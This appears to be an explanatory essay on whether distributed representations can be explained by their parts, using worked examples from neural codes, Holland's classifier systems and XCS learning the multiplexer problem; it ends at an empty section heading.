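# Can a distributed representation be explained by its parts? Classifier systems, cell assemblies and neural networks

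## Distributed representations and what it means to explain one by its parts

In a distributed representation, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many parts, and each part belongs to the patterns of many items. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives the example of text on a computer, where eight binary digits together encode each letter and no single digit stands for a letter. Many neuroscientists and psychologists think that brains represent faces, words and objects in a broadly similar way, and growing evidence suggests that artificial neural networks do too.

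A distributed representation is harder to explain by its parts than a clock, which one can explain by describing what each gear does. Each part of the representation may serve hundreds of items, so it may not have a function that a person could state. Even a complete list of the parts' functions might not explain the whole.

A *unit* is any part that someone proposes as the basis of an explanation, such as a neuron, a group of neurons or an if-then rule in a program. The definition has to be this broad, since even within neural networks *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts as a unit any single number that the network computes from its input, including individual neurons and weighted combinations of them. An *activity pattern* consists of which units are active at a given moment and how strongly. In a *local code*, one unit stands for one item. In a *distributed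 code*, an activity pattern over several units stands for an item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for several items. A distributed code is *sparse* if few units are active for any one item and *dense* if many are.

The standard statement of the idea is Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). They start with a network of simple computing elements and some entities to represent. The obvious scheme gives each entity its own element. In the scheme they defend, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. They present this as one way of building more abstract schemes, such as systems of if-then rules, out of neuron-like parts, not as a rival to those schemes. On their account, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network. The connection strengths persist and can re-create the pattern, and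 every connection helps to store many patterns. They allow elsewhere that the units in such a pattern may have no particular meaning individually. If that is true of a given system, nobody can explain it by listing what its units mean.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what one takes the items to be. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with an older computer model of reading, which has a layer of units for letters and, above it, a layer of units for words. The letter layer is a local code for letters. It is also a distributed code for words, since each word switches on several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. So "is this code local?" has no answer until someone specifies "local for what?" (The same paper notes that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible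 things. In practice one can only estimate how selective it is within a sample.)

### What ten units can do

Ten units, each either on or off, can distinguish 10 items under a local code. If each item instead has exactly three active units, they can distinguish 120 items, the number of ways to choose three units from ten. If any pattern may stand for an item, including the one with every unit off, they can distinguish 2 to the power 10, or 1,024.

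Hinton and colleagues trace the difference to how often each unit is on. An on-off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is active half the time. If all items are equally frequent, a unit in the local code is on for one item in ten and conveys about 0.47 bits. When three of the ten units are active at a time, each unit conveys about 0.88 bits.

The three kinds of code differ in more than capacity. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates them on several other properties, and the table below lists some of his general ratings under the counts for ten units.

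| | Local | Sparse (three active) | Dense (any pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that ten units can distinguish | 10 | 120 | 1,024 |
| Items for which a given unit is active | 1 | 36 | 512 |
| Speed of learning (Földiák) | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
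| Items held at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

Generalisation and interference both come from overlap. In the three-active code, each item shares two of its three units with 21 other items, so whatever the system learns about one item will partly carry over to those 21. This helps when the items really are alike and interferes when they are not. In a local code nothing carries over, because items share no units.

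The number of patterns a code can represent also differs from the number a network can remember. Földiák describes dense codes as having a very high representational capacity but a low memory capacity. Rolls and Treves (1990) found, in simple formal models of associative memory, that sparse coding raises the number of independent associations a network of linear neurons can store.

The second row of the table matters most for explaining the system by its units. A unit in the local code needs a description that fits one item, while a unit in the dense code needs one that fits 512 items and excludes the other 512.

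### Two units and four drinks

The smallest dense code shows what such a description has to do. Two on-off units have four patterns, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the left digit is the left unit's state and the right digit is the right unit's. Here are two ways to assign four drinks to these patterns.

| Drink | Plain code | Crossed code |
|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | 00 | 00 |
| Hot tea | 01 | 01 |
| Iced coffee | 10 | 11 |
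| Hot coffee | 11 | 10 |

No unit stands for a drink in either code. The left unit is on for both coffees, so its activity narrows four possibilities to two, and the state of the right unit determines which of the two it is. Hinton and colleagues describe a distributed code as one that uses each unit for a set of items and represents a particular item as the intersection of the sets whose units are active. In the plain code, this works for hot coffee, the only drink in both the "coffee" set and the "hot" set. To identify hot tea, one also needs to know that the left unit is off, because an inactive unit in a dense code carries as much information as an active one.

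Units that each respond to a broad set of items can together represent an item precisely. Hinton and colleagues considered units that each respond to anything within a certain radius of some point in a space of k dimensions (position, orientation and so on). With n units of radius r, the accuracy with which the active units jointly fix a location grows in proportion to n times r to the power k − 1. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32, although each unit becomes less specific. The gain lasts only while the items present at one time are far apart. When they are too close together, different combinations of items can no longer be distinguished by which broad units are active. Within that limit, the precision is a property of the combination of active units and can't be found by inspecting any one of them.

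The drinks example also helps to distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that a pattern can be decomposed into parts, that there is only one way to decompose it, and that a person can understand the parts.

Both codes decompose, since the two units together identify the drink without error. In the plain code, the units have ordinary names, "coffee" and "hot". In the crossed code, the right-hand unit is on for hot tea and iced coffee, and English has no word for that pair. So the crossed code can be decomposed perfectly without being understood. The two codes are equally dense. Plaut and McClelland likewise distinguish the number of active units from the unrelatedness of the things one unit responds to.

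The choice of parts is also not unique. Four drinks can be split into two pairs by kind, by temperature, or crosswise, so that the drinks in each pair differ in both. Any two of these three splits make a working code. Of the 24 ways to assign the four drinks to four patterns, 8 give both units a plain name and the other 16 leave one unit with the crossed split. In networks that learn, the task and the learning procedure shape the code, so the assignment isn't random, but the arithmetic alone gives no reason to expect a readable one.

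Fixing the units does not quite settle uniqueness either. Let each drink have a price, and write +1 for a unit that is on and −1 for one that is off. Any four prices then fit exactly one formula of the form

price = a + b·L + c·R + d·L·R,

where L and R are the states of the left and right units. The coefficients b and c give what each unit contributes alone, and d what the two contribute jointly. Now suppose the café never sells iced tea. Three prices have to fix four numbers, and infinitely many solutions fit. Reing and colleagues work with the general version, in which a function of n on-off units has one coefficient for each of the 2 to the power n subsets of units. The coefficients are unique if every pattern occurs. In a trained network most patterns never do, so the authors set the output to zero for all the missing ones, which restores a single answer by stipulation.

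Even that answer can mislead. In one of their examples five units take only 4 of their 32 possible patterns, and the output simply equals the state of the third unit. Yet the joint term for all five units gets a coefficient as large as the one for the third unit alone. In fact eight different subsets tie for the largest value, because on those four patterns they all move together. Someone who read the coefficients at face value would report an intricate five-way interaction where one unit is enough. (Reing and colleagues' own method adds a filter to remove such duplicates.)

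### Two senses of "partly active"

People call a group of units *partly active* either when only some of its members are active or when its members are active but below full strength.

Suppose each item is represented by three active units out of ten. If two units are fully on and the rest are off, eight items fit, one for each unit that could be the third. A partial cue works this way in the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe. The cue switches on some of the units, and the connections between units then fill in the pattern that fits best. If instead all three of an item's units are on at two-thirds strength, the total activity is the same, but we know which item it is and are unsure only how strongly it is present.

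Partial activity, in the sense of missing members, is harder even to notice in a dense code. The plain code represents hot coffee as 11. Silencing the right-hand unit leaves 10, which is the complete pattern for iced coffee.

Graded activity can make a local code look distributed. In the reading model with word units, the input "blur" strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for "blue". An observer who recorded only the activity would see several units respond to one word and each unit respond to several words, as in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart once activity spreads among local units. They also saw a use for intermediate strengths, which let a network apply many partially fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. But graded activity also makes a network harder to interpret. Tamkin, Taufeeque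 and Goodman (2023) observe in *Codebook Features* that with continuous activity no feature of a neural network is ever truly off, which greatly increases the number of interactions someone would have to consider.

### Four tests of an explanation by parts

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) set a demanding standard for such an explanation. A model represents its subject in fine grain only if one can specify systematically what all or most of its constituents mean and how their arrangement contributes to that meaning. An ordinary regression equation comes close, since nearly every variable in it stands for something measured. A lattice model of a fluid falls short because its points and update rules correspond to nothing in particular in the fluid, even though it gets the large-scale flow right. Duede argued that the evidence then available did not justify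 treating deep neural networks as fine-grained representations.

That standard bundles several requirements, and a system can meet some without the others. Four tests separate them.

*Reading* tests whether anyone can state the unit's content. In the plain code both units pass. In the crossed code the right unit can be described only by a list, "hot tea or iced coffee", and a list stops being useful long before it reaches 512 entries. A description can also be true of a unit but too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active for pictures of dogs and cats and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, but it also fits the others. "Dog" fits only pictures that activate the neuron, but it misses the cats. Each gets a perfect score on a measure that ignores its kind of error. Another measure counts both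 kinds by taking the overlap between the pictures that fit the description and those that activate the neuron, and dividing it by the union of the two sets. Of the three descriptions "animal", "dog" and "pet", only "pet" gets a perfect score on it. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for this weakness, and only five passed.

*Prediction* requires that the parts yield the whole, including both the item and what the system does with it. "Hot" and "coffee" together yield hot coffee, so the plain code predicts the item. But suppose hot tea and iced coffee have sold out, and another unit should switch on for only those two. This unit adds up weighted inputs from the left and right units and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each weight alone must then exceed the threshold, but their sum must not, because the unit has to stay off for hot coffee. The threshold also cannot be negative,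 because the unit has to stay off for iced tea, when both inputs are zero. No weights satisfy all these conditions. The separate contributions of "hot" and "coffee" do not add up to the response, so the system needs something that detects the combination. The crossed code avoids this problem because its right unit, the one without a name, is already the sold-out signal.

Hinton and colleagues make the same point with three-letter strings that start with w or l, continue with i or e, and end in g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. A final f rules a word out, but w, l, i and e each appear in four of the eight strings, and exactly one of those four is a word, so none of these letters alone helps predict whether a string is a word. Units for the pairs "wi" and "le", together with a unit for f, are enough to tell the words from the other strings.

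For *intervention*, someone changes a part and checks whether the stated effect follows. In the plain code, switching on the right unit turns a cold drink into the hot version of the same drink, whether the left unit is on or off. In the crossed code, the same change turns iced tea into hot tea but hot coffee into iced coffee. The effect depends on the left unit, so no single statement of the right unit's effect on temperature is correct in both cases.

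Removing a unit is a cruder test, and it affects local and distributed codes very differently. If the unit for "time" is removed from the reading model, Plaut and McClelland note, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 letter strings to 20 meanings through 20 shared intermediate units, then removed single intermediate units. Each removal typically caused a few more errors on several words, without eliminating any one word. In 10,000 trials the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. This kind of damage shows that a unit matters, but it doesn't identify any content belonging to that unit.

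*Coverage* is how much of the representation an explanation accounts for. If the four drinks are equally common, a pattern carries two bits, and someone who can read only the left unit has accounted for one of them. Reading both units accounts for everything, provided that each unit is always either on or off. If the "hot" unit also takes intermediate values for lukewarm drinks, then "hot" is only an approximation, and the detail it omits may matter to the rest of the system.

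The same system can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on number sequences from a machine with 100 states. They then forced its internal activity through a codebook, a set of fixed vectors from which each layer can use only a few at a time. The codebook vectors identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Swapping in the vectors for another state shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to that state. But these vectors were parts of the modified network, which produced valid moves only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the original.

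Systems that build their own codes are harder to explain than the drinks, whose code somebody wrote down. In the classifier systems of the computer scientist John Holland, many if-then rules act in parallel, and the rule is the natural unit to try. For brains, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a group of neurons so strongly interconnected that activity in some can arouse the rest. In trained neural networks, even the choice of unit is open, since a network may store more features than it has neurons.

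## How a classifier system represents its world with many rules

A classifier system is a program that learns by trial and error and stores what it learns in a population of if-then rules. John Holland, who had earlier built computer models of Hebb's cell assemblies, proposed the design in 1976 and published the first working version with Judith Reitman in 1978. He revised it in 1980 into the form that remained standard for many years (Bull, 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*).

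The rules communicate through *messages*, strings of 0s and 1s that all have the same length. Each rule has a condition and a message that it posts when the condition is met. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s. A 0 or 1 must match the digit in the same position in a message, and # ("don't care") matches either digit.

A simulated frog might use six-digit messages. From left to right, the digits show whether an object is moving, small, striped, far away and in the air, and whether it is daytime, with 1 meaning yes. A nearby fly at noon is then 110011, and a nearby bird is 100011. The condition 1##### accepts both, as well as every other message about a moving object, for a total of 32 of the 64 possible messages. The condition 11#0## specifies three digits and accepts only 8 messages, including the fly's but not the bird's.

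A rule may also have two conditions, for example one that needs a message from the environment and one that needs a message from another rule. Rules can therefore form chains and loops. Holland (2006) points out in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* that a system with only one or two fixed-length conditions per rule is still computationally complete, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation.

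### One cycle

Holland's 2006 version repeats these steps:

1. Detectors encode the current state of the environment as messages and add them to a shared message list.
2. The program compares every rule with every message on the list and notes which rules have all their conditions met.
3. It deletes all the messages on the list.
4. The satisfied rules compete, and the winners post their messages to the emptied list.
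5. The first learning process, the *bucket brigade*, adjusts the strengths of rules.
6. The second learning process, a *genetic algorithm*, replaces some weak rules with new ones.
7. Effectors, which have conditions of their own, respond to messages on the list and change something in the environment.

In practice, the sixth step happens less often than the others. Booker (1988), in *Classifier Systems that Learn Internal World Models*, reports that every successful implementation left enough time between rounds of rule-making to evaluate the existing rules.

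Because of the deletion in step 3, a message lasts for one cycle unless a winning rule posts it again. Holland compares the list to a television image, which also needs constant refreshing. The message list is the system's momentary state, and the rules are what persists. (The connection strengths play that part in Hinton and colleagues' networks.)

More than one rule can win in step 4. Holland sees no danger of conflict among the winners, since each extra one only adds a message. But conflict arises at the effectors, because the frog can't jump away from an object and snap at it in the same cycle. The system therefore needs a way to choose between rules that call for different actions.

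### Bids and strengths

Each rule has a *strength*, a number that estimates how useful the rule has been. When its conditions are met, the program calculates a bid:

bid = 0.1 × specificity × strength.

Specificity is the fraction of places in the condition that are not #. The designer chooses the constant, here 0.1, which has to be well below 1.

Suppose the frog has a rule with condition 1##### and strength 120 that makes it jump away from moving things, and another with condition 11#0## and strength 100 that makes it snap at small moving things nearby. The message for the fly, 110011, meets both conditions. The first rule has a specificity of 1/6 and bids 0.1 × 1/6 × 120 = 2. The second has a specificity of 1/2 and bids 0.1 × 1/2 × 100 = 5. The second rule wins despite its lower strength because it is more specific, and the frog snaps. The message for the bird, 100011, meets only the first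 rule's condition, so only that rule bids and the frog jumps away.

Holland explained the preference for specific rules in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, published in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985). He assumed that, other things being equal, a rule that requires more information is more likely to be relevant to the situation. Strength can still outweigh specificity, and with these two conditions the jumping rule wins if it is more than three times as strong as the snapping rule.

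Versions differ in how they calculate bids and choose winners. In the 1985 paper, specificity is the number of specified places rather than a fraction, and the constant is 1/4 or 1/8. With 1/8, the two rules would bid 15 and 37.5, so the winner and the ratio of the bids would stay the same. The way winners are chosen makes more difference. In Holland's papers the highest bidders win, but Booker and Bull describe a lottery in which a rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. With bids of 5 and 2, the snapping rule would have only a five in seven chance of winning.

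### How credit travels back along a chain

A winning rule gives its bid to the rules whose messages met its conditions. Suppose the snapping rule's condition was met by the message 110011, which came from an earlier rule that turns raw detector readings into descriptions of objects. The program subtracts 5 from the snapping rule's strength, leaving 95, and adds 5 to the earlier rule's. If two rules had posted messages that met the winner's conditions, each would receive 2.5. A rule that is outbid loses no strength.

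The winner gets its money back, or more, in one of two ways. Its own message may meet the conditions of other rules, which then pay it in turn. Or the environment may deliver a reward, such as food, which the system divides among the rules active at that moment. (Bull notes that Holland's own papers differ on whether all of those rules share the reward or only the one that produced the action.)

Each rule gives some of its strength to the rules whose messages activated it and receives strength from the rules that its own messages activate, so it gains strength only if it receives more than it gives. This solves a problem that Holland took from Arthur Samuel's early machine-learning work on a program that learned to play checkers. The only result is a win or loss at the end of the game, which does not show which early moves made a win possible. The bucket brigade needs no record of the whole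 sequence because strength passes only between rules active on successive cycles.

In an example chain of three rules, A's message activates B, B's message activates C, and C's action earns a reward of 50. All three start with a strength of 100 and a specificity of 1/2, so each bids 5% of its strength. A responds to a message from the detectors, so no rule receives A's bid.

| Strength | A | B | C |
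|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 run | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| After 2 runs | 100 | 102.25 | 187.75 |
| After 3 runs | 100.11 | 106.53 | 228.36 |
| In the long run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reward affects only C on the first run, reaches B on the second and A on the third. Holland acknowledged that credit generally takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the reward. He suggested that rules which stay active over a long stretch could shorten this. A rule active throughout a "going home" plan, for example, would receive credit at the end of the plan and pass it back at the beginning of the next repetition.

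The last row follows from the formula. If a rule receives a steady income each time it wins, its strength rises while its bid is below that income, falls while the bid is above it, and settles when the two are equal. If the rule bids 5% of its strength, a settled bid of 50 means a strength of 1,000. Booker describes the settled bid as a prediction of how much the rule will receive, so a rule's strength summarises its past interactions with other rules and with the environment.

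The same accounting weeds out rules that only appear to contribute. Holland's 1985 paper considers two rules whose messages both meet one of C's conditions. The first rule also changes the environment so that it will meet C's other condition, while the second only posts its message. C often fails to become active after the second rule. When that happens, the second rule loses the strength it bid and gets none back, so it weakens until it no longer competes.

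### New rules from old

The bucket brigade can only rank the rules that exist. The genetic algorithm makes new ones by copying two strong rules and recombining the copies. Bull and Kovacs give small examples in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, writing each rule as a condition and a message separated by a colon. In *crossover*, 000:000 and 111:111 might exchange everything after their second digit, which produces 001:111 and 110:000. *Mutation* then changes single places at random, at a rate of perhaps one in a hundred, so 1#1:0#0 might become 1#1:0#1. A # in the message copies the digit that the condition left open, so the unmutated rule turns 101 into 000 and 111 into 010. The new rules replace existing ones, usually weak ones.

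Holland thought purely random new rules hopeless and compared them to instructions inserted at random into a computer program. Recombination instead reuses fragments of good rules in the hope that they will be useful in other rules. New, unproven rules do little damage because strong rules outbid them in familiar situations.

An ordinary genetic algorithm looks for one best solution, but a classifier system needs many different rules at once. In the 1978 system, according to Bull, the population tended to converge on a single very general rule, so Holland and Reitman ran the algorithm separately on the rules for each of the system's two actions. Bull and Kovacs also describe a 1989 theoretical study by Smith and Valenzuela-Rendón of all eighteen rules with a two-place condition and a one-digit action. On three test problems, the standard algorithm couldn't keep the full set of rules needed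 for a solution. When similar rules had to share their rewards, complete sets survived on two of the three. On the third, crossover between useful rules kept producing useless ones. A classifier system therefore needs more than the standard algorithm to keep its rules varied, and if it loses that variety, it has no different rules left to combine.

### Defaults, exceptions and models

The frog's two rules form a small *default hierarchy*. The jumping rule is the default, a general rule that is often wrong but better than no rule. The snapping rule is an exception that covers some of the cases in which the default is wrong. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, so the hierarchy can grow to cover more and more specific cases. Holyoak (1989) describes the general rules as governing the system's expectations until more specific rules override them.

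Holland argued that such hierarchies would emerge without anyone designing them, because an exception helps its default survive. When the frog sees a fly and the snapping rule wins, the jumping rule doesn't lose strength on an action that would have brought no reward.

In the long run, though, Holland's bid formula undermines this arrangement. Suppose each rule earns 8 when its action is right and nothing when it is wrong. If the exception takes all the flies, the default wins only when it is right, so both rules earn 8 per win and both bids settle near 8. The default's strength is then about 480 and the exception's about 160, a threefold difference that cancels the advantage of being specific. If the highest bidder wins, the exception can still win narrowly, because each mistake lowers the default's bid a little. If a lottery picks the winner and the frog meets flies and birds equally often,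 the default still wins about 41% of the flies. Bull reports that people who built Holland's full system found it hard to get the behaviour he had envisaged, even after many modifications, and that modern classifier systems rarely use default hierarchies.

When a hierarchy does work, it needs fewer rules. To cover the same 32 messages with rules that never overlap, the frog would need three: 10#### and 11#1## for jumping, and 11#0## for snapping. The difference is larger for narrower exceptions. If the exception specifies all six digits, the hierarchy needs two rules where non-overlapping rules would number six.

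Holland saw these hierarchies as models of the world. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain the idea in *Adaptive Computation*, their survey of his work. A model sorts the states of the world into classes and has rules for getting from one class to the next. It is valid if it makes no difference whether one first lets the world move on and then classifies the result, or first classifies the state and then applies the model's rule. In symbols, if h assigns each state x to its class, F takes the world to its next state, and G takes the model to its next class, then

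h(F(x)) = G(h(x)) for every state x.

A mapping that meets this requirement is a *homomorphism*. The requirement is very demanding if applied strictly. Suppose a model has the classes "moving object" and "stationary object" and the rule that stationary objects stay stationary. The rule is correct for a nest but wrong for a resting insect that is about to fly off. Their current states belong to the same class but their next states belong to different classes, so no choice of G can be right for both.

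One remedy is to split the class and write new rules for each half. Holland instead kept the general rule, accepted that it is sometimes wrong, and added an exception for resting insects. The result is a *quasi-morphism*, a homomorphism with tolerated exceptions. A learner can start with a few broad classes, which are useful immediately, and refine them only where predictions fail. In *Induction* (1986), which Holland wrote with Holyoak, Nisbett and Thagard, the learner uses rewards and punishments from the environment to learn both the classes and the rules between them.

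Booker's program GOFER put part of this into practice. It used one classifier system to learn categories of objects and passed the results to a second, which earned rewards only when it acted on those categories correctly. In a simple two-dimensional world, it learned to find food and avoid noxious things. Booker thought experiments with classifier systems had so far been relatively small in scope.

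### Tags

So far every digit in the frog's messages has described something outside the frog. Holland also allowed for *tags*, parts of a message that determine which rules respond to it. For example, each message could start with two extra digits, with 01 marking messages about hunting. Rules whose conditions begin with 01 would respond only to those messages. If the rules' own messages also begin with 01, the rules form a group that works together, somewhat like a subroutine in a program. Holland compares tags to the headers on internet messages.

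A # in the tag makes a rule more general. A condition that begins with 0# matches messages tagged 00 or 01, so one rule can serve two groups. The genetic algorithm alters tags along with the rest of a rule, so new groups can form and old ones can merge as the system learns.

The tag 01 corresponds to nothing in the pond. If every condition spells out its tag in full, replacing 01 with an unused tag in all the rules that send or accept it would not change the frog's behavior. A tag's meaning depends entirely on which rules it connects, which is one reason a learned set of rules may be hard to understand even when each condition is easy to read.

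### A new situation from old rules

Holland wrote that categorization is "the system's major weapon for combating the environment's perpetual novelty", and *A New Approach to Encoding Actions in Classifier Systems* starts from this remark. In his 2006 paper, he adds that a system can respond by combining rules, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every possible situation.

Suppose the frog has three more rules, which post descriptions but don't call for any action. The table shows which of these rules respond to each of four objects. The frog has met the first three objects before, but not the fourth, a wasp.

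| Condition | Posts | Fly (110011) | Bird (100011) | Striped caterpillar (011001) | Wasp (111011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1#0## | "within reach" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1###1# | "flying" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ##1### | "striped" | no | no | yes | yes |

The system has no rule specifically for wasps, but the wasp is the only one of the four that activates all three rules. This combination gives the system a new description, each part of which comes from experience with something else. The code is therefore distributed, and each rule applies to many objects, because the first two conditions accept 16 messages each and the third accepts 32. A local code would need a separate rule, with no # in its condition, for each of the 64 messages.

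A classifier system can describe an object correctly and still respond badly to it, because other rules have to use the description. The frog's snapping rule does not test for stripes, and 111011 also meets its condition.

The full description may not even get onto the message list, because in the standard system the list has a fixed size and rules compete for room on it. Suppose there is room for only two of the three descriptions and the rules are equally strong. The "striped" rule specifies one place and the others specify two each, so it makes the lowest bid and its message is left out. The remaining messages, "within reach" and "flying", are exactly the pattern for a fly. As with the hot coffee that became iced coffee when one unit turned off, losing one member of a pattern can leave the complete pattern for something else.

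The evidence that real classifier systems reuse old rules in this way is limited. Holland and Reitman's 1978 system learned a larger maze faster after learning a small one with seven locations. But an ideal solution to the small maze needed only two rules, one for going left and one for going right, and the system used one rule at a time to choose its action. The result therefore shows that old knowledge helped with a new task, but not that several rules together described a new situation.

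Later systems still combined the contributions of several rules but dropped much of the earlier design. XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995 and on which most modern classifier systems build, has no bidding. Each rule predicts the reward for an action, and the genetic algorithm favours the rules that predict most accurately over those that bring the most reward. To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of all the matching rules that recommend it, giving fitter rules more weight. The result can differ from the prediction of every individual rule. If one rule predicts 100 and another, a third as fit, predicts 40, the system's prediction is 85.

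Holland wrote that the interactions between the parts of such a system need studying as well as the parts, and he rejected the idea that one could just add up the parts' behaviours. For example, if someone deletes the frog's snapping rule, the frog starts to jump away from flies, even though the jumping rule still has the same condition and the same message.

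## What can be read from a learned set of rules

Each rule in a classifier system is a short string of symbols, and anyone who knows what the symbols stand for can work out when the rule applies. If explanation by parts works for any learning system, it should work for a classifier system.

The *six-bit multiplexer* is a good problem to try this on. It is the most widely used test problem in research on classifier systems, according to *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* (Kovacs and Kerber, 2004). The input has six binary digits. The first two form an address, a number from 0 to 3, which selects one of the four remaining data digits, and the correct output is the selected digit. For example, in 101101 the address is 10, which is binary for 2. Counting starts at 0, so the address selects the third data digit, and the output is 0.

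Eight rules solve the problem:

| Address | Rule for output 1 | Rule for output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 001### → 1 | 000### → 0 |
| 01 | 01#1## → 1 | 01#0## → 0 |
| 10 | 10##1# → 1 | 10##0# → 0 |
| 11 | 11###1 → 1 | 11###0 → 0 |

Each of the eight rules specifies three digits and so accepts 8 of the 64 possible inputs. No input meets the conditions of two rules, so together they cover all 64. The rules are also easy to put into words. The first means "if the address selects the first data digit and that digit is 1, answer 1". Someone who has read all eight knows how the multiplexer works and what a system with only these rules will do with any input.

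### Other rules that are just as good

Butz, Pelikan and colleagues list the rewards that various rules receive on this problem in *Automated Global Structure Extraction For Effective Local Building Block Processing in XCS*, where a correct answer receives 1,000 and a wrong one receives 0. The rule 001### → 1 always receives 1,000, as does 0#11## → 1, which isn't in the table above. This second rule leaves the second address digit open and requires the first two data digits to be 1. The address then selects one of those two digits, so the answer is 1 either way. The rule also accepts eight inputs, four that meet the condition 001### and four that meet 01#1##.

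The same trick works for any two addresses that differ in one digit. For output 1 it gives 0#11##, 1###11, #01#1# and #1#1#1, and the same patterns with 0s in the data places give four more rules for output 0. So there are eight overlapping rules that are exactly as accurate and as general as the eight in the table. (Two further rules, ##1111 → 1 and ##0000 → 0, are also always right, but each accepts only four inputs.)

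Learning that improves rules one digit at a time does not favor either kind. The rule ##1### → 1 receives an average reward of 625, because it is right whenever the address is 00 and half the time otherwise. Specifying a second data digit gives ##11##, which averages 750, and then adding an address digit gives 0#11##, which averages 1,000. Adding the two address digits one at a time instead gives 0#1###, which also averages 750, and then 001###.

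The neat reading therefore also requires the set of rules to be as small as possible. For the multiplexer, only one set meets this requirement. The input 001000 matches 001### and none of the overlapping conditions, because the selected data digit is the only one on. Each of the eight rules in the table is indispensable for the same reason. The eight overlapping rules on their own would cover only 48 of the 64 inputs.

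For other problems, there is more than one smallest set of rules. Suppose the input has three digits and the output should be 1 unless all three are the same. The rules 0#1, #10 and 10# cover the six inputs with output 1, and so do 01#, 1#0 and #01. No two rules can cover all six, so both sets are minimal, but they share no rules. Two people could therefore each find a perfect and minimal explanation of the same behaviour and disagree about every rule that produces a 1.

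The number of alternatives grows with the size of the problem. A multiplexer with k address digits has 2 × 2^k neat rules and k × 2^k overlapping rules that are just as accurate and general. With 6 address digits and 64 data digits, it has 128 neat rules and 384 overlapping ones.

### Simple ideas that need many rules

The multiplexer is unusually easy to describe with 0s, 1s and #s. Butz and colleagues also consider a five-digit problem in which the output is 1 if most of the digits are 1. A complete set has ten rules like 111## → 1 and ten like 000## → 0. None is redundant, because some inputs meet only one condition, as 11100 meets only 111##. The input 11111 meets all ten conditions for output 1.

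Each of these rules is easy to read, but none of them contains the idea of a majority. A person can find that idea only by looking at the whole set and noticing that its conditions cover every way of choosing three digits from five.

Another of their problems is to decide whether the number of 1s among the first four digits is odd. The fifth digit is irrelevant. A rule that leaves any of the four relevant digits open is right only half the time, so the system needs 16 rules to cover 32 inputs. These rules are little more than a list of answers, although a person could state the principle in one short sentence.

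### What XCS learns

Wilson's XCS, which favours accurate rules, is usually limited to 400 rules when it learns the six-bit multiplexer, and identical copies count towards that limit. In *Studying XCS/BOA Learning in Boolean Functions*, Butz and Pelikan (2006) therefore use the number of different rules to measure how far a population has compressed its solution.

XCS tends towards general rules because it breeds new rules from the *action set*, the rules that match the current input and recommend the chosen output, but deletes rules from the whole population. General rules match more often, so they get more chances to reproduce. Bull gives a formula for this effect in a random population. If s is the average share of specified digits in the population, the average share in an action set is s / (2 − s). For example, when half of all digits in the population are specified, the average in an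 action set is a third.

This gives 001### no advantage over 0#11##, since each accepts eight inputs. But XCS is also more likely to delete a rule whose action sets usually contain many other rules. If the population holds one copy of each of the sixteen rules, the action sets of a rule like 001### contain two rules on average, and those of 0#11## two and a half. The overlapping rule is therefore about 25% more likely to be deleted. This pushes the population towards the neat set but does not guarantee that it gets there.

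Tim Kovacs proposed in 1997 that XCS can find a complete, accurate and maximally general description of a problem. In *XCS Classifier System Reliably Evolves Accurate, Complete, and Minimal Representations for Boolean Functions* (1998), he reported that it does so reliably for functions of binary digits, which include the multiplexer.

Even a perfect XCS population contains more than the table of eight rules. XCS learns to predict the reward for every output, including wrong ones, so it also keeps rules such as 000### → 1, which always earns nothing and accurately predicts a reward of 0. The smallest complete set for XCS therefore has 16 rules, and someone who took every rule as a recommended output would misread the eight that are always wrong.

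### Correct answers from unreadable rules

Correct answers alone don't show that a system has found readable rules. Kovacs and Kerber gave XCS 400 random rules for the six-bit multiplexer and switched off the genetic algorithm, so the rules stayed fixed. The system could adjust only each rule's predicted reward and its fitness, which determines how much its vote counts. It still reached 100% accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, and did so sooner than the full XCS.

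Each digit of a random condition had a 30% chance of being a #, so only about four of the 400 rules would have one of the eight conditions in the table, and about half of those would recommend the wrong output. On average, about 30 rules match each input. Many of them are like 0010#1 → 1, which is always right but matches only two inputs and specifies two irrelevant digits. The system gets the answer right because the accurate rules outweigh the inaccurate ones in the vote.

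Random rules do less well on larger problems. On the 11-bit multiplexer, 800 random rules reached about 86% accuracy and 3,200 reached about 98%, while the full XCS reached 100% with 800. Kovacs and Kerber conclude that accuracy on small problems is poor evidence that a system has discovered good rules. Their result also means that two populations can give identical answers even if only one contains rules worth reading as an explanation.

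### Symbols without a human meaning

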